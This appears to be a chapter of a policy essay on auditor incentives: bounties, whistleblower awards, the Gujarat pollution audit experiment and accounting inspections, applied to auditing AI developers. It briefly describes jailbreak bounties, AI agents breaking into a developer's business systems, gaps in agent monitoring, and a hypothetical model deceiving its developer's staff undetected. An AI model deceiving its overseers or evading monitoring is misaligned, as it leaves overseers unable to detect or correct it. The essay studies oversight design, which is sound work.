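The programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, leaves whistleblowers more dependent on officials. They report violations to the agency, which decides whether to bring a case, and can receive up to 30% of what it recovers. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, up from 48 awards worth $60 million the year before. The firm still thinks the agency has become stingier. Enforcement has declined. *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This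 One* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion. Awards often come years after the recoveries that fund them, so smaller recoveries will probably reduce future awards.

The legal basis for whistleblower suits is also contested, despite their long history. A Florida court had held that they violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officials. An appeals court threw out that ruling on September 1, 2026, as Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) explains, but left other constitutional objections undecided. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expect a petition to the Supreme Court.

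### Do the awards expose and deter fraud?

Comparing frauds where a reward was available with frauds where it was not gives better evidence that rewards work than large recoveries do, since recoveries can also rise when there is more fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore sue for a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

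Health care differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards, and the study could count only frauds that someone eventually uncovered. Still, the gap is large, and the study found no sign that the stronger incentives had produced more frivolous suits. Employees also had good reason to want compensation. In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, the whistleblowers said their employers had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

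Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examines Medicare spending after major whistleblower suits. Spending on the kinds of care in question fell, and the savings over five years were several times what the suits recovered. This suggests that bounties prevent some violations as well as detecting them.

A likely explanation is that an employee usually comes across the evidence at work. She is paid a salary either way, so she loses nothing if she never sees a violation, whereas the auditor in *Both eyes open* loses money if she deters everyone. The reward only has to persuade the employee to report what she sees, and it can keep deterring companies for years without anyone collecting it.

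Suppose the developer whose monitor covered only two thirds of its AI agents for forty days were fined $5 million, and the law gave 15% to 30% of the fine to whoever reported the gap. An engineer who reported it could earn between $750,000 and $1.5 million. If twenty engineers knew about the gap and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%, slightly better than a good auditor's detection rate in the model. If the reward raised each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would be 88%. The true figures would be lower because engineers talk to one another and each may hope that someone else will take the risk, but a company that wants to hide something would still have to worry about all of them.

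A percentage reward could tempt an employee to wait while the fraud grows. The False Claims Act limits this temptation by paying only the first person to file.

The existing schemes cover few AI safety failures. The False Claims Act requires a fraud on the government, which might include a developer lying about its security when selling to a federal agency. The SEC's programme requires a violation of securities law. It may become more relevant now that developers are selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, because an employee could report a false statement to investors about safety. A developer that breaks a promise to the public without misleading investors or a government customer may owe no fine from which to reward whoever reported it.

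### When the company pays for the bad news

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for reports of security flaws. The company writes the rules, decides which reports qualify, and usually promises not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. A valid report leads to a repair rather than a penalty because the flaw is normally a mistake, not an offence, and the company wants to learn of it before a criminal exploits it.

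This makes a bug bounty very different from a regulator's bounty, where the company loses when the auditor succeeds and so has a reason to obstruct her. With a bug bounty, both gain from a find. But bug bounties work only for failures that the company wants to know about, and a company is unlikely to offer a reward for proof that, for example, its chief executive overruled the safety team.

Rewards for reporting software flaws can cost developers little. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for flaws in two web browsers. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security researcher and produced around a quarter of the vulnerabilities that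 the developer fixed. Part of the saving comes from not paying testers who search and find nothing.

Bug bounty programmes tend to uncover fewer flaws as they age. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* that the chance of discovering another flaw drops faster than companies can reasonably raise the reward, so testers move to new programmes where easy flaws remain. A mature product may therefore get little attention when its remaining flaws are hardest to find.

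A company can also pay for a report, or receive one free, and then do little about it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes work by Alt Security, a cybersecurity firm, on products that use a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, but testers often wait to publish until a fix is ready, which would produce the same pattern.

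AI developers have extended bounties from security to safety. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a range of dangerous questions its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks are well suited to bounties because the developer can check a claim by repeating the attack. But OpenAI required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learned only what the company chose to disclose.

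### Protection for testers whom nobody hired

Many outsiders test AI models uninvited, and a developer can suspend their accounts or accuse them of breaking its terms of use or anti-hacking laws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to commit to two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits if the researchers followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps with a university or another independent body deciding who qualifies. Several developers already offered legal protection for security research, but it often did not cover research on harmful model behaviour.

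*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected company, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. None of these measures requires a reward, and researchers who want to publish may care more about protection than money.

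A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on what good faith means. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours, and called the result a "wake-up call for every company in America". According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages through weaknesses in other companies' software.

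Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached its models, source code or users' conversations. It also said they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting.

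Cathedral had worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, so Anthropic had to some extent invited the testing. Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company, read Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

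A bounty was probably the smallest reward available to Cathedral, which sells security tools to companies and the government and which investors had valued at $1.4 billion. Breaking into a famous AI developer is excellent advertising for such a business, whatever else motivated the break-in. One of Cathedral's founders had also reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic. These interests do not make the findings false, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing them down, less than a month before its shares began trading. A safe harbour would not have settled the dispute, because it protects only those who follow its rules, and the two sides disagreed about whether Cathedral had. An independent referee with access to both sides' logs might have been able to settle it.

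### False alarms and failures out of reach

Every successful scheme has someone other than the reporter check the claims, which makes inventing a violation risky. The Justice Department investigates whistleblowers' claims, and a software company tries to reproduce a reported flaw. But checking costs money, and AI has made plausible reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, estimated in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's vulnerability reports were genuine. He ended the project's bounties in January 2026. If checking a report takes $200 of an engineer's time and one in twenty is genuine, each genuine report costs $4,000 before any reward. Under Becker and Stigler's rule, unsuccessful enforcers should pay the defendant's costs. In the same spirit, a refundable deposit would discourage careless reports, though it would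 also discourage honest testers with little money.

Exaggerated findings are harder to deal with than invented ones. Anthropic and Cathedral agreed that the researchers had got into some systems, and argued mostly about how much that mattered. A scheme that pays more for serious findings gives testers a reason to describe every finding as serious, and gives the company that pays a reason to describe it as minor.

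Bounties can therefore help AI safety a good deal where a failure is easy to confirm and someone can notice it. Jailbreaks and many security flaws qualify, because outsiders can find them through the public product. An outsider could not find the gap in the developer's monitoring, but the developer's engineers already knew about it, and a whistleblower award might persuade one of them to report it.

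Rewards are much less useful for exposing failures that nobody has noticed. A model might deceive the company's staff so well that no employee suspects anything. Searching for such deception could take months of work inside the company and would probably find nothing. If the search cost $500,000 and had a one in a thousand chance of success, the reward would have to be $500 million to make it worthwhile. Paying an auditor to search would be far cheaper, although someone would then have to check that she had searched properly.

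Bounties also need a rule that settles what counts as a violation. METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, and the two disagreed about how to interpret evidence that both had seen. Paying METR for each threshold crossed would have given it a financial stake in one interpretation.

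## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

Few auditors work for bounties or vigilant pay. Usually the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays her a fee and can choose someone else next year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on how this arrangement affects audits, conducted with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, so the researchers could measure the auditors' honesty directly.

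### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers took the Gujarat government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering outside audits of heavily polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

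The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was around 24,000 rupees, while the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Before the experiment, auditors, plants and the board all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

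The sample consisted of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use her.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
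3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeats backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors received accuracy pay, which depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

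Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the backchecks showed that 59% did.

Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The auditors also missed many very low readings. They seem to have invented much the same number for clean plants as for dirty ones because that was cheaper than measuring.

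The plants might have caused some of the gap, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters, whereas the backchecks were unannounced. However, this would have lowered readings across the range, so it does not explain why so many were just under the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, as the rate fell from about 29% to about 5%. They were still not entirely honest. For particulates, 39% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks at the same group of plants.

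About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

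The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board punished violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70% of the board's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits therefore changed the behaviour of plants that had a lot to lose from them. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad finding may improve as little as the moderately dirty plants did.

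Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, even though the law allowed the board to close them for failing to file.

### Why the auditors became more honest

The new system paid better than the old one, so it might have attracted better auditors without changing anyone's behaviour. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system than at their other plants. Their reports differed with their incentives, even though the people, training and equipment were the same.

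This comparison also makes it unlikely that higher fees helped merely by making audit firms richer, since a richer firm could have done better work everywhere. But when the researchers use the backchecks to account for real differences in pollution between the plants, the result for these firms points in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts and the sample was too small to test them separately. The researchers doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, backchecks do little to stop auditors from seeking a reputation for leniency. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip measurements. And if nobody checks her work, she can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

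Accuracy pay started a year after the other parts of the new system, which provides some evidence about its separate effect. During the first year, reported pollution fell at plants under the new system, presumably because they were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which suggests that auditors became more truthful. But the researchers also reallocated auditors at the start of each year, which may have contributed to the jump. They also had no backchecks from the comparison group until near the end, so they couldn't tell whether the reports became more accurate relative to that group's.

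The amounts also suggest that pay for accuracy was not the only influence. By the researchers' estimate, an auditor who had been inventing her figures would have to spend another 26,000 rupees per audit to do the work properly, which would leave her with 26,500 even at the top rate. If she kept inventing figures, she would have 35,000 at the lowest rate. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have kept cheating. Those who stopped may have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme, or may have preferred honest work once the fee covered it.

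The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest, and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result is unsurprising, but the lesson had not had much influence, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. gulzar05 also accepted that the trial helped reformers overcome resistance inside the pollution board.

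### What happened to the reform

The board's leadership approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the original scheme, did not approve the changes until 2015. Software then began assigning auditors at random, and plants had to pay a fixed price. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can't use the money to get a friendlier auditor. Auditors were still being allotted "through randomization" in 2020, according to a notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

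The board did not adopt the backchecks. As of 2019, its officials read the audit reports but sent nobody to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors prevented the board from adopting them. Without backchecks, the board also had no basis for paying auditors according to their accuracy.

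India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports for 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Its *Other important issues* (2022) noted that figures in the reports did not match those from the board's inspections and from automatic monitors. Only six reports included a calculation of total air pollution, and five of those calculations were wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not read the reports. The CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated".

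The CAG did not compare these reports with earlier ones, so they may still have been better than the ones plants used to buy. But random assignment and a fixed price did not guarantee good audits when nobody repeated the measurements and the regulator was short of staff.

Other states have been slow to adopt Gujarat's system. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of it but changed nothing. In August 2025 the national government adopted rules for environmental auditors across India. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules let companies hire auditors to check their compliance. It adds that the rules forbid other financial ties between a company and its auditor but do not address the conflict of interest from the audit fee.

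*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis by two students published by Law and Other Things, says that India's national rules provide for random selection of auditors. Presumably this applies to audits that the government commissions. The analysis adds that an official's report overrides an auditor's when the two conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. In June 2026 the environment minister presented third-party audits as mandatory for industries (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026). India is therefore expanding outside audits without having adopted all the reforms that the experiment tested.

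### Credit ratings, vehicle tests and factory audits

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. During the four years when issuers paid Moody's but investors still paid S&P, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds on which it could expect larger fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. The conflict of interest was greater for these bonds, because larger fees gave S&P more reason to please the issuer and less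 creditworthy issuers had more need of a generous rating.

That pattern makes it hard to believe that S&P just became more optimistic in 1974. But the comparison has no backcheck to show which ratings were accurate. Moody's was already taking issuers' money, so its ratings aren't a reliable benchmark, and S&P's earlier ratings might have been too harsh. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang that examines accuracy more directly, using the complex debt securities involved in the 2008 financial crisis. Inside a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

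When auditors compete for clients, a company can replace a careless auditor with a better one, but it can also choose a more lenient one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers chose where to have their cars tested and wanted them to pass. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

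The researchers argue that competition encourages this kind of misconduct especially when firms cannot compete freely on price. Fixing the auditor's fee, as Gujarat did, could therefore make matters worse if companies can still choose their auditor, because leniency would be one of the few ways left for auditors to compete. A licensing scheme with many private auditors of AI developers would have the same weakness if each developer could pick its own auditor.

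These results are associations, and facilities with many competitors may differ from isolated ones in other ways, such as the cars they test. But the loss of customers after failed tests is what one would expect if drivers were looking for lenient facilities.

Clothing, electronics and other brands rely on private auditors to check working conditions at factories in their international supply chains. Either the buyer or the supplier may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. A buyer has some reason to want the truth, because a scandal at a supplier can damage its brand, while a supplier mostly wants to keep the contract.

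Payers were not assigned at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may have had better conditions to begin with. Money was also only one of several influences the study found. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and teams reported fewer if they had less experience or training or consisted only of men. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would therefore not be enough if the new auditor lacked the skill to find violations.

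Across these industries, auditors tend to be more lenient when they depend on the company they audit for income. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, where researchers assigned auditors' incentives at random and checked their reports against independent measurements. The other studies make it less likely that the result was peculiar to Gujarat.

### When reputation keeps auditors honest

The standard defence of company-paid auditing is that auditors depend on their reputation for business. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, summarises the same argument for rating agencies, which is that they rely so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking it. However, it also notes that several papers have found that who pays affects the ratings.

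The risk of losing other clients is most likely to keep an auditor honest when she has many small ones. Suppose each client pays her $1 million a year, and she will lose one of them if she reports honestly. If she lies, there is a 10% chance that someone will expose her, and she would then lose 30% of her business for a year. With 100 clients, lying saves her $1 million but costs an average of $3 million, so she tells the truth. With five clients, lying still saves $1 million but costs an average of only $150,000, so she has a strong incentive to lie. Since only a few companies build the most capable AI models, an auditor who specialises in them and lives off their fees would be in the same position as the auditor with five clients.

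Which reputation helps an auditor also depends on what clients want. In Gujarat, plants mostly wanted cheap reports that showed compliance, so being known as lenient brought in business. The pollution board could have countered this by rewarding plants that hired trustworthy auditors, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. Even so, Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence from related work that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices there. Presumably a few plants needed reports that others would believe.

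An AI developer might likewise prefer a strict auditor if it needed to persuade a sceptical government or insurer that its models were safe. It would have less reason to choose a strict one if it only needed to show that it had been audited, which could happen under proposed laws that let developers pay their own verifiers.

Finally, mistakes have to come to light while the auditor still has something to lose. It may take years to discover that a bond rating was wrong, and by then the people who gave it may have changed jobs. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large auditors than in fragmented ones, but they think recent American history shows that without a regulator it isn't reliable even in markets with a few large auditors. The Enron scandal of 2001 happened even though some accounting firms were among the best-known names in business.

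### How accuracy pay differs from bounty pay and vigilant pay

An auditor on bounty pay wants to find violations, and one on vigilant pay wants to avoid missing any. One on accuracy pay wants her report to match what a second team would find. The differences are easiest to see by comparing what she earns in each case:

| What happens | Bounty pay | Vigilant pay | Accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company complies, and she says so | Nothing | Full payment | High payment |
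| The company complies, but she reports a violation | Bounty, unless someone disproves the claim | Full payment | Lower payment if a backcheck disagrees |
| The company violates the standard, and she says so | Bounty | Full payment | High payment |
| The company violates the standard, but she reports compliance | Nothing | No payment if the violation comes to light | Lower payment if a backcheck disagrees |

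Accuracy pay is the only one of the three that directly discourages false alarms. It also avoids the main problem with bounties, because an auditor can earn as much from a clean plant as from a dirty one, so she loses no income if her work persuades every plant to obey the law.

Auditors in Bova and colleagues' model grew complacent under vigilant pay once companies behaved well, since a careless auditor then had nothing to miss. Accuracy pay largely avoided this in Gujarat because even a clean plant produces a particular pollution reading, which an auditor who doesn't measure it will probably guess wrong. Duflo and colleagues see backchecks as a substitute for Rahman's planted failures, since pollution naturally varies enough to make planting unnecessary.

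Paying auditors for accuracy works less well when an audit asks a yes-or-no question and the answer is nearly always the same. Suppose 95% of AI developers keep their promise to monitor every agent. An auditor who always writes "promise kept" without looking will be right 95% of the time. A careful auditor who catches 60% of the broken promises and raises no false alarms will be right 98% of the time, so paying for accuracy would do little to reward the extra work. It would be better to ask what percentage of agents the monitor covered on each of the last forty days, which is worth measuring even when there is no violation.

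Backchecks could also support vigilant pay by showing the government what auditors miss. If they covered 20% of audits and were always accurate, the payment would have to exceed five times the extra cost of good auditing. Detection becomes more likely over many audits. If an auditor invents figures on ten visits, and a college has a 20% chance of repeating each visit, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be backchecked.

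The Gujarat formula, however, averaged the differences for six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution, and as published it seems to let a reading that is too high for one pollutant offset one that is too low for another. Paying for accuracy also gives an auditor little reason to look for anything the backcheckers won't measure, such as a danger that nobody thought to list.

The backcheckers need incentives of their own. In Gujarat they came from engineering colleges that never audited the kind of plants in the experiment, so they had no business there to protect. But Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Only a few hundred specialists evaluate AI models, so it would be harder to find a second team with no ties to the first, and the developer would have to give that team the same access to its logs.

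## Does inspecting and penalising auditors improve their audits?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a public body, has regularly checked the work of American company auditors for more than twenty years. Gujarat's pollution board never adopted regular checks of this kind. The PCAOB selects some of each firm's audits, reads the files and reports where the auditors had too little evidence for their conclusions. It can also fine auditors or ban them. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them, so accounting is a long-running test of how much inspection can achieve while this conflict of interest remains.

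### What Enron changed

Enron was a Texas energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have put both fees at risk by refusing to approve the accounts. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored the warning signs because it did not want to lose Enron's business.

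Andersen had problems beyond the size of its fees. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* describes common criticisms of the firm's structure: partners had strong financial incentives of their own, and local offices had become hard for the firm's leaders to control. Even when people at Andersen knew the right accounting answer, the firm had no reliable way to make sure it was followed. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

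Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made several changes:

- Audit firms can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, although the firm can keep the client.
- A committee of directors from outside management hires the auditor.
- Auditors must also judge many companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate.
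- The PCAOB inspects every firm that audits companies listed in the United States.

Rotating auditors probably improves audits less than it seems to. A new partner has no friendships with the client to protect and may notice things the old one had stopped seeing, but her firm still wants to keep the client's fees. Britain also makes listed companies change audit firms periodically, and Koivula and Tlaie want similar rotation for outside assessors of AI companies. But in Gujarat, where an audit firm could serve a plant for only three years in a row, the next firm wanted the plant's business as much as the last one had, and auditors still invented readings.

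The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the number of deficient audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for a year. It then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems, as it did in *PCAOB Posts One New Inspection Report and Two Expanded Reports* (2026).

### Do inspections change audits?

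The effect of inspections is hard to measure because every American firm that audits listed companies is subject to them, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found one among foreign auditors. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States often use auditors from their own country, and some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect those auditors. China and certain European countries blocked inspections because of legal conflicts and concerns about sovereignty, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*.

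Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than auditors it could not inspect, and issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began, so better auditors in the countries the PCAOB could access are unlikely to explain the results. The difference appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

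However, one of these measures, the going-concern opinion, is doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared common measures with the PCAOB's inspection data. Several predicted which audits inspectors would find deficient. But audits that ended in a going-concern opinion were more likely to be deficient, perhaps because some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. Lamoreaux's other two measures therefore deserve more weight.

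*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines US inspectors' findings rather than whether an inspection took place. Auditors had been reporting fewer weaknesses in companies' internal controls, and the SEC suspected that they were missing some. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this part of the audit. DeFond and Lennox measured how many of each firm's inspected audits had deficiencies in this area, as a share of the total, and how often the firm then gave clients an adverse opinion, meaning that their controls had a serious weakness. They compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

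Audit firms with worse inspection results became stricter. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm with few deficiencies (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for one with many (the 90th). The extra adverse opinions seem to have gone to companies that deserved them, because auditors became more likely to criticise clients whose accounts were misstated at the time. The study covers only 2010 to 2013, and inspectors did not choose audits at random, but it is good evidence that criticism from inspectors can change what auditors report.

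DeFond and Lennox also describe a study by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, which uses the fact that the PCAOB inspected most American firms before most foreign ones. If inspections make accounts more credible, share prices should react more strongly when a company announces surprising earnings. The study found that they did after the company's auditor had been inspected. This shows that investors trusted the figures more, but not whether their greater trust was justified.

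Inspections may also improve auditing by driving out bad auditors. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, according to *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011). The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided reviews by other accountants or broken PCAOB rules, and they had worse results when reviewed. Their former clients were then more likely to receive going-concern opinions. Given Aobdia's finding, this increase is weaker evidence of better auditing than the poor records of the firms that left.

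### Paperwork, clients and the four biggest firms

Auditors complain that inspectors often penalise them for poor documentation, or for reasonable differences in judgment. They are partly right, since a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB explains this in its 2026 report on KPMG, which lists 8 of 64 audits as having too little evidence behind them. An auditor who fears inspectors may well spend time perfecting her files instead of questioning the client.

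But auditors issued more adverse opinions, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only improved their paperwork. DeFond and Lennox also found that audit fees rose after bad inspections, which suggests that firms were doing more work. The increase was clear only at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, perhaps because smaller firms' clients were unwilling to pay for the better audits that inspectors wanted.

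Clients have given auditors little reason to care about inspection results. Earlier research cited by DeFond and Lennox found that American firms did not lose significant market share after bad reports, while auditors who issue adverse opinions may be more likely to lose the client. An auditor can therefore lose business by satisfying the inspectors. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*, Logothetis recounts being told in 2026 that the directors who hire auditors had "tuned out the PCAOB".

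Pay inside the firm may matter more. According to interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, a bad inspection harms an auditor's own pay and chances of promotion. That gives her a reason to be careful even when the firm's clients don't mind a bad result, but it also gives her a reason to cheat. KPMG once obtained leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect, and both organisations dismissed staff over it, according to Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles*.

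Critics also blame the rules for reducing competition. *The PCAOB Needs to Revisit Its Approach if It Genuinely Wants to Help Small Public Company Auditors*, a statement on the PCAOB's website, warns that new requirements will make small firms leave faster, and quotes a founding board member who expected less choice and higher fees for small companies. If the firms that leave are mostly bad ones, some loss of choice is worth accepting. Mid-sized firms also do poorly. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in about half the audits they examined at eight such firms in 2024.

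A more serious problem for enforcement is that a few firms dominate the audit market. Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (the Big Four) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. There were five such firms until Andersen collapsed, and the remaining four presumably know that a government would hesitate to impose a penalty that could leave only three.

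### Inspections compared with lawsuits

Investors who lose money because of false accounts can also sue the auditors. Lawsuits have some advantages over inspections, since damages tend to grow with the harm and investors can sue even if the regulator is short of money or sympathetic to the industry. But investors can usually sue only after a failure has come to light. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, they must also show that the auditor knew about the fraud or was reckless, not merely careless.

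Suppose a firm can save $500,000 by skipping work on one audit, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that the work would have caught a fraud that later comes to light. The threat of a lawsuit would make skipping the work unprofitable only if damages averaged more than $100 million. Now suppose the firm has 800 listed clients, and inspectors examine 64 of its audits at random and always notice missing work. The chance of being caught is 8%, so a penalty above $6.25 million would make skipping the work unprofitable.

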